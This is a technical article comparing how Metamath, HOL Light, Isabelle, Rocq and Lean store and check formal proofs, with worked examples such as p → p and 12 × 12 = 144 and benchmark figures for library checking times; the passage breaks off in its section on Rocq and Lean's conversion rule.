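# Proof size and checking speed in Metamath, HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (Coq) and Lean

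## Proof scripts, proof objects and the programs that check them

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, in enough detail that a computer can verify each proof down to the axioms. Mathematicians have used proof assistants to remove doubts about very long arguments, such as the proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, and engineers use them to verify compilers and operating systems. AI systems now also write many formal proofs. In September 2026, Lean Pool, an archive of mathematics for the proof assistant Lean, held 211 completed projects, of which AI had written 102 and helped write another 39 (Ilin, *Lean Pool*, 2026). Anyone who generates thousands of proofs has to check all of them, including the faulty ones, so the amount of computation each check takes matters in practice.

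Checking time seems to vary widely between systems. In *checkmm.cpp*, a post to the Metamath mailing list, Bartlett (2025) timed a program that verified Metamath's main library, more than 45,000 proofs, in 0.64 seconds. A year later, a complete build of Mathlib, Lean's main library, took Ilin 36 minutes on 16 processors. The large libraries of HOL Light, Isabelle and Rocq also take minutes or hours. In *Metamath and Metamath Zero* (2023), Mario Carneiro, who has helped to maintain both Metamath's library and Mathlib, placed their sizes in the same order of magnitude.

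Some of this gap comes from the design of the systems, the size of the libraries and the quality of the checking programs, but much of it exists because Bartlett and Ilin timed different operations.

### One word or 26,323 steps

To prove 2 + 2 = 4 in Isabelle or Lean, a person can state the theorem and add a single word, `simp`, which starts a program that looks for a proof by rewriting both sides. Metamath has no such command, so its proof lists every step. One of the first is (2 + 2) = (2 + (1 + 1)). This step cites an earlier theorem, oveq2i, which derives (C F A) = (C F B) from A = B. The proof also specifies what replaces each letter: 2 for A, (1 + 1) for B, 2 for C and the plus sign for F. The checking program makes the replacements and compares the result with what the step needs. According to the Metamath documentation, this takes "only a substitution and an equality check". The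 remaining steps regroup the brackets and apply the definitions of 3 and 4.

The proof of the theorem oveq2i cites earlier theorems in turn. Following all these citations back to the axioms of set theory leads through 2,913 subtheorems with 26,323 steps in total, and the longest chain of citations is 184 theorems deep. The numbers are so large partly because 2 and 4 are complex numbers in this library, which constructs complex numbers out of sets. In textbooks, the construction takes up perhaps 70 pages of set theory and nearly all of Edmund Landau's 136-page *Foundations of Analysis*. A checking program goes through this material once. When a later proof uses 2 + 2 = 4, the program looks up the statement without rechecking its proof.

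A **proof script** is what a person or an AI writes, a series of commands and hints, such as `simp`, from which the system constructs a proof. A **proof object** is the complete proof as data, which a program can verify without searching. **Elaboration** turns the script into a proof object, or into a sequence of basic steps that the system carries out and then discards, and it includes all the automated search. The **kernel** is the part of the system that must be correct to keep false theorems out. A bug in the search program behind `simp` may waste an hour or produce an invalid proof, which the kernel will reject, but no similar check protects against a bug in the kernel.

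Carneiro argues for separating proof writing from proof checking because they need programs with opposite qualities. Someone writes a proof once, with the help of a large program that is comfortable to use, while computers check it many times, often automatically after each change to a library. The checking program should be small, fast and trustworthy.

The idea predates all five systems. In 1967 the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language for writing complete mathematical theories that a computer could check, and in 1976 L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated all of Landau's book into it. The **de Bruijn criterion**, which takes its name from this work, requires a proof assistant to produce proofs that a small independent program can check. A sceptic then doesn't have to trust the large system, and can write a second checker if the first seems doubtful. Metamath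 satisfies the criterion most clearly. Carneiro counted 19 known verifiers for it in 2023, and its home page lists five, written in five programming languages, that routinely check the main library. One of them, in Python, has about 300 lines.

A checker can also serve as a **gate**, which lets an AI's output through only if the checker accepts the accompanying proof. Lean Pool operates such a gate. Its projects must not contain `sorry` (Lean's placeholder for a missing proof), unchecked declarations, or axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Ilin describes a further review of whether the formal statement matches the project's advertised result. No proof checker can settle this, because a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

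### Five systems and their libraries

Norman Megill created Metamath around 1990. It has no built-in logic. Each library, called a database, states its own axioms, and the program's only built-in operation is substitution. The largest database, set.mm, starts from the usual axioms of set theory. In June 2025, David A. Wheeler counted 45,488 proofs and 1,401 definitions in set.mm, in reply to Huch's question in *Size of Metamath/set.mm* (2025). A second database, iset.mm, does not assume the law of excluded middle and had 14,462 proofs.

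HOL Light, by John Harrison, dates from the 1990s and implements classical higher-order logic, in which one can quantify over functions and properties as well as objects. Its kernel has ten primitive rules, one of which takes the theorems s = t and t = u and returns s = u. HOL Light follows the **LCF approach**, named after a system that Robin Milner and collaborators developed at Stanford and Edinburgh in the early 1970s. Theorems are values of a protected type in a programming language, and only the kernel's rules can create such values. Every theorem must therefore have been derived by valid steps, so the system does not need to record them. The size of HOL Light's library is the hardest of the five to judge. The library is not on Huch's list of proof libraries with more than a million lines, but in 2023 HOL Light had proved more of the theorems on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 well-known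 theorems than Metamath, which had proved 74.

Isabelle, which Lawrence Paulson began at Cambridge and first released in 1986, also belongs to the LCF family. According to *A formally verified proof of the prime number theorem*, its guarantee rests on a small number of constructors in an underlying typed programming language. Isabelle supports several logics, but most users work in Isabelle/HOL, whose logic is similar to HOL Light's. The Isabelle distribution contained more than 700,000 lines of theories in 2019, according to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019). The Archive of Formal Proofs is a collection of contributed developments that build on the distribution, and Isabelle's developers keep them working as the system changes. The archive's *Statistics* for August 2026 list 1,024 entries, about 325,400 lemmas and 5.42 million lines, up from 2.25 million lines in 2019.

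The French research institute Inria has developed Rocq since the 1980s. The system was called Coq until 2025, when its developers chose a name that recalls Rocquencourt, the institute's site near Paris. The old name remains in older papers and in many file names and commands. Rocq's logic is a dependent type theory, in which a proposition is a type, a proof is an expression of that type, and the kernel is a type checker. Rocq has no single central library. *Growing Mathlib (2025)* puts Mathematical Components, the best-known library for pure mathematics, at 150,000 lines, and the formal proofs of the four colour theorem and the Feit–Thompson theorem at a similar size each. Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because *FormaTheoria (2026)* gives about 150,000 lines for Feit–Thompson with its supporting libraries, but only about 40,000 for the theorem itself.

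Much of Rocq's material is verified software, such as the compiler CompCert, rather than mathematics. *Hidden Theorems* (2026) searched GitHub and found 339,000 Rocq files containing theorems, 251,000 Lean files, and 183,000 Isabelle and HOL Light files combined. These counts are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because ordinary programs share one of the file extensions used in the Isabelle and HOL Light search, and a lot of older work was never put on GitHub.

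Lean is the youngest of the five. Leonardo de Moura started it in 2013 and based it on a type theory close to Rocq's. Its users concentrate their mathematics in one coherent library, Mathlib, which began in 2017. Rothgang reports in *Growing mathlib* that they finished moving it to Lean 4, the current version of the language, in 2023. By Ilin's count, the library grew from 140,000 lines in 2020 to 2.33 million in September 2026. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang 2026) reports 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors as of August 2026.

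Dividing one of these totals by another is not very informative. Mathlib's published totals include computer-generated statements, as emerged when Huch (2025), in *Size of lean/mathlib*, asked Lean users how to count theorems by a method common to all systems. For example, a single annotation makes Lean derive a theorem about addition from one about multiplication. Searching for the words "theorem" and "lemma" excludes these statements, but it also misses real results, such as one that is roughly the Heine–Borel theorem, which appears in Mathlib under the keyword "instance".

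Lines are no better as a unit, because one line with `simp` or `blast` can stand for a proof that Metamath writes out in full, while set.mm stores its proofs as compressed blocks of text that nobody types by hand. Carneiro still considered lines of the compressed file the closest available measure of human effort. Mathlib has about six times as many theorems as set.mm by the published totals, but that ratio probably depends as much on the libraries' conventions as on how much mathematics they contain.

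### Three operations under one name

**Rebuilding** a library means running all its proof scripts again from source, including any proof search. **Re-checking** it means verifying stored proof objects again without running the scripts. A third operation is to write the proof objects to an **export file**, in a plain format that outside programs can read, and verify that file with an **independent checker**, a program separate from the proof assistant. People call any of these "checking the library", and not every system offers all three.

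| System | Rebuild from source | Re-check stored proof objects | Independent check of an export file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath | No search to repeat, since the source contains the proofs | The same pass over the same file | The same again: all verifiers read the published format |
| HOL Light | The ordinary way to check | Ordinary use stores none | Needs a special recording of the kernel's steps |
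| Isabelle | The ordinary way to check | Only if the user has switched proof objects on | Needs recorded proof objects |
| Rocq | Runs the scripts and stores proof objects | A companion program reads the compiled files | Usually needs a translation into another checker's language |
| Lean | Runs the scripts and stores proof objects | The kernel goes through the compiled files again | Many checkers read one export format |

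For Metamath the three operations are one, which makes it easy to draw a misleading comparison. Ilin's rebuild of Mathlib used 8.99 hours of processor time, about 50,000 times Bartlett's 0.64 seconds for Metamath. The rebuild included finding proofs as well as checking them, because it repeated the searches for every `simp` call in Mathlib. Bartlett's figure covers only checking and leaves out the time that set.mm's contributors spent finding their proofs, by their own reasoning and with proof-writing tools.

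An export file allows a closer comparison. The Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"* uses one that contains all of Mathlib, 5.9 gigabytes in 112.1 million lines. In late November 2026, Lean's official kernel took 33.7 minutes to check it, and the fastest independent checker took 63 seconds. Metamath's lead therefore falls from a factor of 50,000 to roughly 3,000 against the official kernel and 100 against the fastest checker. Even these ratios are loose, because the arena reports virtual CPU time, not clock time. It calculates this by dividing the number of instructions a checker executes by six billion per second.

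Metamath's verifier and Lean's kernel also check slightly different things. Metamath treats a definition as another axiom and relies on separate tools to check that definitions are sound. The documentation of Metamath Zero, Carneiro's successor language, lists this as one of the gaps in Metamath's verification. Lean's kernel checks definitions itself.

In his 2023 slides, Carneiro calls checking Metamath proofs "massively faster" than checking Lean, Coq, Isabelle and HOL Light proofs, and attributes this to Metamath storing proofs rather than proof scripts. This explanation holds for HOL Light and Isabelle, where ordinarily only the script remains after a session. It holds only in part for Rocq and Lean. Their source files contain scripts, but a build saves proof objects, which can be checked without repeating the proof search. If checking these objects in Lean is still slower than checking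 Metamath proofs, the cause must be the work Lean's kernel does for each proof or the size of the proofs.

### What designs, benchmarks, logs and bug reports can establish

A system's design shows what its checker must do at each step and which parts of the system users have to trust, but measuring the checker's speed takes benchmarks. These are most informative when many programs read the same file. In the arena, the slowest checker that accepted Mathlib took about 50 times as long as the fastest. Lean's logic and library cannot explain the difference, because they were the same for every checker.

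No such controlled test exists between systems, because no large library exists in native form in all five. Translation is a poor substitute. When Metamath Zero's tools convert proofs into OpenTheory, an exchange format for the HOL family, the proofs grow about thirtyfold, so the time a checker takes on them would depend as much on the translation as on the checker's design.

Build logs show how long a project takes to build on stated hardware, but they combine search, compilation and kernel work in one total. Ilin's log comes from a single run on a shared machine and appears in an appendix that AI largely wrote. A bug report can prove that a kernel once accepted a false statement. A short list of such reports is harder to interpret, because the kernel may be sound or few people may have tried to break it.

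## Checking by explicit steps in Metamath, HOL Light and Isabelle

Metamath, HOL Light and Isabelle all derive theorems through chains of small inferences. A Metamath checker reads the chain from a file, while the kernels of HOL Light and Isabelle check each inference as a running proof script produces it.

### Metamath's one rule

A Metamath proof is a list of labels. Each label names either a hypothesis of the theorem or an earlier axiom or theorem. The checker reads the list from left to right and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile of statements that it adds to and takes from only at the top. When a label names a hypothesis, the checker puts that hypothesis on the stack. When a label names an axiom or theorem, the checker goes through five operations:

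1. It looks up the hypotheses of the cited theorem and takes the same number of statements off the top of the stack.
2. It reads off what replaces each variable. Some hypotheses only declare a variable, as in "φ is a formula", and the formula in the matching place on the stack is the one that replaces φ.
3. It makes these replacements in the remaining hypotheses and compares the results with the stack, symbol by symbol.
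4. It checks the theorem's disjoint-variable conditions, which forbid certain replacements.
5. It makes the same replacements in the theorem's conclusion and puts the result on the stack.

At the end, the stack must hold exactly one statement, the theorem. The Metamath book compares the procedure to an old Hewlett-Packard calculator, on which entering 2, 3, + gives 5.

The disjoint-variable conditions replace the textbook rules about free and bound variables. One axiom of logic has the form φ → ∀x φ, meaning that if φ is true, then φ is true for every x. This is safe only when φ does not contain x. With x = 0 for φ, the axiom would read "if x is 0, then everything is 0". The axiom therefore has the condition that x and φ have no variable in common. When a proof cites it, the checker lists the variables in the expression that replaces x and those in the expression that replaces φ. In every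 pair with one variable from each list, the two variables must differ, and the theorem being proved must itself declare them disjoint.

### "p implies p" on the stack

The theorem p → p looks too obvious to need a proof, but it is not among the usual axioms. Its derivation uses two axioms and one rule:

- ax-1: φ → (ψ → φ)
- ax-2: (φ → (ψ → χ)) → ((φ → ψ) → (φ → χ))
- ax-mp: from φ and φ → ψ, infer ψ

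Three abbreviations, which Metamath does not use, keep the formulas short. Let Q be the goal (p → p), let R be (p → Q), and let S be (p → (Q → p)). Ax-1 gives R and, with a different replacement for ψ, S. Ax-2 gives S → (R → Q). One use of ax-mp yields R → Q, and a second yields Q. These are the five steps in the Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem idALT*, which notes that several logic textbooks print the same proof.

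The web page leaves out the steps that build formulas. Before a proof can replace φ with R, it has to show that R is a formula. It does this with another axiom, wi, by which (φ → ψ) is a formula whenever φ and ψ are. The full proof begins with the labels p, p, p, wi, wi. Each p puts "wff p" on the stack ("wff" stands for "well-formed formula"). The first wi replaces the top two entries with wff (p → p), which is wff Q, so the stack holds wff p and wff Q. The second wi combines these into wff R.

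The table continues from there, with one group of labels per row. The sign ⊢ marks a statement that the checker has accepted as proved. The stack is listed from bottom to top.

| Labels in full | Compressed | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| p p p wi wi | AAABZBZ | wff R |
| p p wi | F | wff R, wff Q |
| p p ax-1 | AAC | wff R, wff Q, ⊢ R |
| p p p wi p wi wi | AFABB | wff R, wff Q, ⊢ R, wff S |
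| p p p wi wi p p wi wi | GFB | wff R, wff Q, ⊢ R, wff S, wff (R → Q) |
| p p p wi ax-1 | AFC | wff R, wff Q, ⊢ R, wff S, wff (R → Q), ⊢ S |
| p p p wi p ax-2 | AFAD | wff R, wff Q, ⊢ R, wff S, wff (R → Q), ⊢ S, ⊢ (S → (R → Q)) |
| ax-mp | E | wff R, wff Q, ⊢ R, ⊢ (R → Q) |
| ax-mp | E | ⊢ Q |

The rule ax-mp has four hypotheses: φ is a formula, ψ is a formula, φ holds, and φ → ψ holds. At the first ax-mp, the checker takes the top four entries, replaces φ with S and ψ with (R → Q), confirms that the other two entries match, and puts ⊢ (R → Q) in place of all four.

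The full proof has 40 labels, and 35 of them only build formulas. The sequence p p wi, which builds Q, occurs seven times. The middle column shows the compressed format, in which set.mm stores its proofs. The letters A to E stand for p, wi, ax-1, ax-2 and ax-mp. The letter Z copies the top entry of the stack to a second memory, the heap. The first Z saves Q and the second saves R, and F and G then push them onto the stack when they are needed. This shortens the proof to 28 letters.

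A saved entry can be a proved statement as well as a formula, so a long argument that a proof needs ten times appears in the file once. White (2022), who was writing a verifier, asked in *What does Z mean in compressed proofs?* whether it could legitimately skip the repeated steps, and Carneiro replied by describing this stack and heap. Skipping the steps is legitimate because the checker has already verified them. Another developer in the same discussion had changed a Python verifier to check compressed proofs without expanding them first, which made it four times as fast.

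Named theorems let a whole library reuse proofs, much as the heap lets a single proof reuse its earlier results. In *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms*, Wernhard and Zombori (2025) treat a Metamath database as a grammar that compresses a set of gigantic proof trees. A proof would become such a tree if it repeated the proof of a theorem each time it cited one, directly or indirectly.

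### What a Metamath proof costs to check

To apply a general theorem to a particular case, most proof assistants have to find replacements that make two expressions identical. This is called unification, and in general the algorithm is fairly complicated. The Metamath book calls Metamath's version "intentionally trivial". The proof has already put every replacement on the stack in a fixed order, so the checker has only one candidate to test, and it rejects the proof if that candidate doesn't fit.

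The checker also has no rule for evaluating 2 + 2 or unfolding a definition, so a proof that needs either step must cite a theorem for it. The checker therefore cannot run a long computation that the proof file does not spell out.

At each step, the checker substitutes expressions for the variables in the hypotheses and the conclusion, then compares the resulting hypotheses with the stack. This takes time proportional to the number of symbols involved, so the total checking time is roughly proportional to the number of steps multiplied by the average size of the expressions after substitution.

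In ordinary mathematics the expressions stay short, but the format doesn't guarantee this. A proof can save any formula X with Z, fetch it again and apply wi. This adds three or four letters to the proof and produces (X → X), which is twice as long as X. Forty rounds take about 150 letters and produce a formula of 4.4 trillion symbols. A checker that stores formulas as strings would run out of memory. Human contributors have no reason to write such a proof, but anyone who accepts Metamath files from unknown authors or from an AI would need a memory limit.

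### Metamath Zero

Carneiro began Metamath Zero in 2019, and his slides list this kind of growth among the problems he set out to fix. Metamath Zero uses two files where Metamath uses a single source file. People read the specification file, which states the axioms, the definitions and the theorems of interest. The proofs are in a binary file that only programs read. This file uses numbers in place of all names, so looking up a theorem usually takes one memory access.

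Metamath Zero's main change is how the verifier stores expressions. Metamath treats a formula as a string of symbols, while Metamath Zero stores it as a node that holds the main symbol and pointers to the parts. The formula Q is one node, and R is another node with pointers to p and to Q. If a formula contains Q twenty times, it has twenty pointers to the same node. Forty rounds of doubling create forty nodes instead of trillions of symbols.

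Shared nodes also make comparison fast. If every expression is stored only once, two expressions are equal exactly when they are the same node, so the verifier can check equality by comparing two pointers, however large the expressions are.

This requires that no expression be stored twice, and in Metamath Zero the program that writes the proof is responsible for ensuring that. According to the Metamath Zero paper, the verifier creates an expression node only when the proof file instructs it to, and it doesn't look for duplicates. If a proof builds the same formula twice and the two copies later have to match, the verifier will reject it, even though the reasoning is correct. The compiler that produces the file avoids this by collecting all the expressions in a proof and merging the identical ones. In a small example from the paper, which derives b → a from a, the proof uses the formula b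 → a in three places. The file contains instructions to build it once, save it and fetch it twice.

For the same reason, every step in the file includes its intended conclusion. A Metamath checker computes the conclusion of a cited theorem by substitution. The Metamath Zero verifier instead reads the conclusion from the file and compares it part by part with the theorem's general statement. Where the general statement has a variable, the verifier compares one pair of pointers without looking inside the expression that replaces the variable. The amount of work therefore doesn't depend on the size of the substituted expressions, which accounts for half of the work in Metamath.

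The remaining factor is the size of the general statement. If a proof has length n and the longest theorem statement has length m, checking takes at most a constant times mn steps, or O(mn) time. Statements are short compared with proofs, so in practice the time is nearly proportional to n. A proof reaches the worst case only by citing one enormous theorem repeatedly. Carneiro gives the example of a theorem whose statement contains a number k written as k successive additions of 1 to zero. A proof can cite this theorem k times and still have a length proportional to k, because all the citations share the big number, but the verifier processes the whole statement each time and does about k² work. For k = 10,000, that would be 100 million operations for a proof of tens of thousands of instructions. Carneiro considers such proofs contrived, and checking even this one takes far less time than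 an ordinary Metamath checker would need for the doubling formula.

Several smaller decisions also save time. Each node stores the set of variables that occur in it, typically in eight bytes, so the verifier can check for disjoint variables without searching through expressions. The verifier also handles definitions, which Metamath leaves to other tools, but every unfolding must be explicit in the proof. Memory use stayed under one megabyte even for the largest proofs in set.mm.

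To test the design on a large library, Carneiro translated set.mm, which then had more than 23,000 proofs. Most of the translation only changes the notation. One logical difference is that Metamath allows two variables in a theorem to stand for the same variable unless a condition forbids it, whereas Metamath Zero requires them to be distinct, so the translator sometimes has to turn one theorem into two. In 2019 the verifier checked the translated library in under 200 milliseconds, or less than 9 microseconds per proof. The fastest ordinary Metamath checker at the time took 0.7 seconds on a 1.6 GHz processor. The comparison favors Metamath Zero because its time excludes parsing the text, resolving the names and merging the duplicate expressions, which the translator had already done.

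An arithmetic library that Carneiro wrote directly for Metamath Zero takes far longer to compile than to verify. It derives about 1,000 theorems from the Peano axioms for the natural numbers, including the Chinese remainder theorem and a theory of lists. Carneiro wrote it in Metamath One, a more comfortable language with tactics for programming small proof searches. In the first version of the paper, compiling the library took 5.5 seconds and verifying the result took 2 milliseconds, a ratio of 2,750 to 1. A later version reports 306 milliseconds for compilation, with a new compiler in Rust instead of Haskell, and the same 2 milliseconds for verification. Most of the original gap thus came from a slow compiler. Compilation still takes about 150 times as long as verification because the compiler runs tactics, works out the replacements and merges expressions, but Metamath Zero does this work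 once per change to the library instead of once per check.

The library has since grown to 2,723 axioms and theorems. In *Carnap Ten Years Later*, Leach-Krouse (2026) measured checking times of 6.1 milliseconds for Carneiro's verifier and 7.1 milliseconds for a new one written in Zig. That is still about 2 microseconds per theorem, although the hardware was probably different. Leach-Krouse maintains Carnap, a website where more than 45,000 students have practised logic, and wants its server to verify a proof every time a student submits one. At this speed, the server can run the check as part of saving the submission.

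### HOL Light: theorems checked as they are made

HOL Light's counterpart to Metamath's rule is a set of ten primitive rules, which are functions in the programming language OCaml. Separate functions introduce axioms and definitions. In the table, λx. t means the function that takes x to t.

| Rule | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `REFL` | an expression t | t = t |
| `TRANS` | s = t and t = u | s = u |
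| `MK_COMB` | f = g and x = y | f(x) = g(y) |
| `ABS` | s = t, with no assumption about x | (λx. s) = (λx. t) |
| `BETA` | a function applied to its own variable | (λx. t)(x) = t |
| `ASSUME` | a formula p | p, under the assumption p |
| `EQ_MP` | p = q and p | q |
| `DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE` | p, possibly assuming q, and q, possibly assuming p | p = q, without those two assumptions |
| `INST` | a theorem and replacements for its variables | the theorem with the replacements |
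| `INST_TYPE` | a theorem and replacements for its type variables | the theorem with the replacements |

Almost all of HOL Light's rules concern equality. It has no rules for "and", "implies" or "for all" because it defines these from equality and functions. Three axioms complete the logic: one about functions, one that provides a choice operator, and one that asserts that an infinite set exists.

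The proof of p → p is quite different in HOL Light, which defines p → q as the equation (p ∧ q) = p. The task is therefore to prove (p ∧ p) = p. `ASSUME` gives p under the assumption p, and a few more steps give p ∧ p. In the other direction, `ASSUME` gives p ∧ p under the assumption p ∧ p, and a few more steps give p. `DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE` combines the two results into (p ∧ p) = p and removes both assumptions. `EQ_MP`, applied to the definition, turns the equation into p → p. A user never sees these steps because a ready-made function, `DISCH`, carries them out.

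Each rule checks its input. When a program calls `TRANS` with two theorems, the kernel verifies that both are equations and that the right side of one agrees with the left side of the other. It then returns a new theorem, or an error message if the check fails. This takes about as much work as a step in Metamath and happens when the theorem is created. Programs can then reuse the theorem any number of times without checking it again.

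The LCF approach saves a lot of space. A program can make a hundred million inferences and keep only the final theorem, whereas a Metamath file has to contain every step its theorems need. This is a strong argument for using the LCF approach for long automatic calculations, such as the numerical parts of the Kepler proof.

HOL Light has to repeat any proof search when it checks a theorem again in a new session, because only the scripts are kept, and a script does not record which inferences succeeded. For example, a script might call `MESON`, a command that looks for a proof in first-order logic. `MESON` explores many possible proofs outside the kernel and passes only the successful one through the kernel's rules. When HOL Light reruns the script, `MESON` repeats the whole exploration, including the dead ends. The kernel's inferences may take only a small part of this time, but HOL Light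 cannot rerun them without repeating the search.

Users can save a memory image containing all the theorems and load it later. This avoids the wait but doesn't recheck the proofs, so anyone who loads the image relies on the earlier run and on nobody having altered the file. Rechecking the proofs without repeating the search requires a modified kernel that records every rule it applies, and these records take up the space that HOL Light otherwise saves.

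### Isabelle: larger steps, and proof terms on request

Isabelle's kernel also protects its theorem type, but some of its operations do much more in a single step. Its small built-in logic, Pure, has implication (⟹), "for all" and equality. Users state the axioms of other logics, including HOL, in Pure. Proving p ⟹ p in Pure takes two primitive steps, assuming p and then discharging the assumption.

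Most proofs in Isabelle work backwards from the goal by **resolution**, which is also a kernel operation. Isabelle represents an unfinished proof as a theorem whose premises are the remaining goals. To prove A ∧ B, it starts from the trivial theorem (A ∧ B) ⟹ (A ∧ B), meaning "the goal follows if we can prove the goal". The rule for "and" is P ⟹ Q ⟹ P ∧ Q. Resolution matches the rule's conclusion with the open goal, which sets P to A and Q to B, and returns the theorem A ⟹ B ⟹ (A ∧ B). This replaces the original goal with two smaller ones. The proof is complete when no premises remain. With HOL Light's primitive rules, the same step would take a series of assumptions, replacements and deductions.

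Finding that P must be A is a unification problem, which Metamath's format avoids and HOL Light leaves to programs outside the kernel. Isabelle solves it inside the kernel. The problem is difficult there because variables can stand for functions and predicates. For example, the rule for replacing equals with equals ends in P(t), where P is any predicate. If t is a, P(t) can match the goal a = a in four ways, because P(x) can be x = x, x = a, a = x or a = a. Each choice leads to a different new goal, so the kernel has to return a sequence of possible results, and the calling program may have to try several.

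Isabelle first tries a restricted kind of unification, which always terminates and has at most one most general solution. Most problems in practice are of this kind. For the others, it uses an algorithm by Gérard Huet, which finds a solution whenever one exists but may run forever when there is none, so Isabelle limits the depth of the search. Leach-Krouse describes the drawbacks of Huet's algorithm from experience with the first version of Carnap, which used it to match students' proof lines with the rules of more than fifty textbook systems. The algorithm made new systems quick to add, but its backtracking slowed the program down and its complexity led to bugs. Carnap used the algorithm more heavily than Isabelle does, and the two programs share no code, so we can infer little from this about how much time Isabelle spends on unification. But it illustrates why the designers of other kernels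 have preferred to keep unification out.

Isabelle records a **proof term** for each theorem if the user asks for it, a feature Stefan Berghofer and Tobias Nipkow described in 2000. A proof term is an expression that represents assumptions as variables and proofs of implications as functions. The proof of p ⟹ p is λh. h, the function that takes a proof h of p and returns it unchanged. Applying a proof of A ⟹ B to a proof of A gives a proof of B. A few constructions therefore replace the table of kernel operations: variables, functions, applications, and references to axioms and earlier theorems.

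A proof term records only the result of unification. If resolution found that P must be A, the term contains the rule with A in place of P. A separate checker can verify this without searching, much as a Metamath checker does, but it still has to simplify expressions. For example, if P is replaced by the function that takes x to x = a, and the proof applies it to b, the checker must work out that the result is b = a.

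Isabelle can record proofs at three levels of detail. The lowest level records only the use of oracles, which are outside programs whose results the kernel accepts without proof. The middle level adds the statements that the oracles supplied, and the highest adds complete proof terms. Users normally leave the highest level off because the terms take up a lot of memory. Without the terms, checking the proofs again requires rerunning every script, as in HOL Light.

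### 12 × 12 = 144 by explicit steps

Explicit steps are easy to count in arithmetic, where the number of steps depends on how a library writes its numbers. In the Peano axioms, as Carneiro states them for Metamath Zero, every number is 0 or the successor (suc) of another number. Two axioms define addition, a + 0 = a and a + suc b = suc (a + b), and two define multiplication, a × 0 = 0 and a × suc b = a × b + a.

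If 12 is written as the successor function applied twelve times to 0, the multiplication axioms reduce 12 × 12 to twelve additions of 12 in 13 applications. Each addition takes 13 applications of the addition axioms, one for every successor and one for the final 0. The total is 13 + 12 × 13 = 169, not counting the steps that substitute each result into the surrounding expression. In general, a × b takes ab + 2b + 1 applications. That is exactly one million for 999 × 999 and more than 10¹⁸ for two ten-digit numbers, which is too many to store or check.

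Decimal notation avoids this. Suppose that 12 abbreviates 10 × 1 + 2, and that the library contains the tables for adding and multiplying single digits. It also needs a few general theorems, each with an easy proof from the laws of arithmetic:

- **Multiply a digit:** if N × b = C and x × b = r, then (10N + x) × b = 10C + r.
- **Add to the last digit:** if x + y = r, then (10A + x) + y = 10A + r.
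- **Add two numbers:** if A + B = C and x + y = r, then (10A + x) + (10B + y) = 10C + r.
- **Combine:** if N × M = P, N × y = T and 10P + T = U, then N × (10M + y) = U.

The proof then follows the method that children learn at school.

| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | multiplication table |
| 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | multiplication table |
| 3 | 12 × 2 = 24 | multiply a digit, from steps 1 and 2 |
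| 4 | 12 × 1 = 12 | N × 1 = N |
| 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | addition table |
| 6 | 12 + 2 = 14 | add to the last digit, from step 5 |
| 7 | 0 + 4 = 4 | addition table |
| 8 | 120 + 24 = 144 | add two numbers, from steps 6 and 7 |
| 9 | 12 × 12 = 144 | combine, from steps 3, 4 and 8 |

Nine citations replace 169. A Metamath proof would also need labels to build the expressions, as in the proof of p → p.

Multiplying two d-digit numbers this way takes d² single-digit products and nearly as many sums. If each product or sum uses one table entry and one general theorem, the total is 4d² − 2d − 1 steps, ignoring carries. For d = 2 that is 11 steps, though the example needs two fewer because multiplying by 1 is easy. Two ten-digit numbers take 379 steps, and two hundred-digit numbers take 39,799. Carries add more digit sums, perhaps doubling the count, but it still grows quadratically.

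The time to check these steps can grow faster than their number. Many of the statements contain numbers with d digits or more, and a checker that stores expressions as strings reads all the digits each time, so its total work grows roughly as d³. Metamath Zero stores 144 as a node that points to 14 and 4. Adding a digit to an existing number therefore creates only one new node, and the work stays close to d².

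The choice of base also matters. Metamath Zero's arithmetic library uses hexadecimal, and Carneiro's slides show a tactic that proves 19 × 120 + 2 = 2282 in this notation. In hexadecimal, 12 is the single digit c and 144 is 90, so a complete multiplication table for single digits would contain 12 × 12 = 144 as one entry.

HOL Light and Isabelle use binary numerals, in which 12 is 1100 and 144 is 10010000. The command `NUM_REDUCE_CONV` in HOL Light or `simp` in Isabelle goes through the digits, picks the theorem that applies to each, and passes it to the kernel. Users write one line however long the numbers are, but the kernel still performs every inference and repeats them all each time someone rebuilds the library.

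## Checking by computation in Rocq and Lean

In Rocq and Lean, a proof of 144 = 144 also proves 12 × 12 = 144. Both kernels can run programs, and they treat the two statements as the same because 12 × 12 evaluates to 144. The proof object shrinks to a single short expression, and the kernel does the arithmetic each time it checks the theorem.

### Proofs as typed expressions

In most programming languages every expression has a type, such as number or text, and the compiler rejects a program that passes text to a function on numbers. Rocq and Lean check proofs with the same mechanism, since propositions are types and proofs are expressions of those types. As in Isabelle's proof terms, a proof of A → B is a function from proofs of A to proofs of B. A proof of "for all n, n + 0 = n" is also a function, which returns a proof of 5 + 0 = 5 when given 5. The type of the result depends on the input,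 hence the name dependent type theory.

To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of each part of the expression, mostly with three rules:

- A variable has the type that its declaration gives it.
- If b has type B whenever x has type A, then the function λx. b has the type "for all x of type A, B". When B does not mention x, this is simply A → B.
- If f has the type "for all x of type A, B" and a has type A, then f(a) has type B with a in place of x.

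The last rule combines the inference ax-mp with the substitution of an expression for a variable, which Metamath keeps separate. When a proof cites a theorem, the proof object supplies the replacements as arguments, so the kernel doesn't have to search for them, just as in Metamath.

Most of the difficulty is in checking that a has type A. The kernel infers a type for a and compares it with A. Metamath would require the two types to match symbol by symbol, but Rocq and Lean also accept some types that don't match exactly.

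### The conversion rule

Under the **conversion rule**, an expression of type A also has type B if A and B compute to the same expression. Computing means applying a function to its argument, replacing a defined name with its definition, or evaluating a recursive function on a known input. *A Lazy, Concurrent Convertibility Checker* (Courant and Leroy, 2025) gives the example of 2 + 2 = 4, which follows from the reflexivity of equality (everything equals itself) with no deduction steps.

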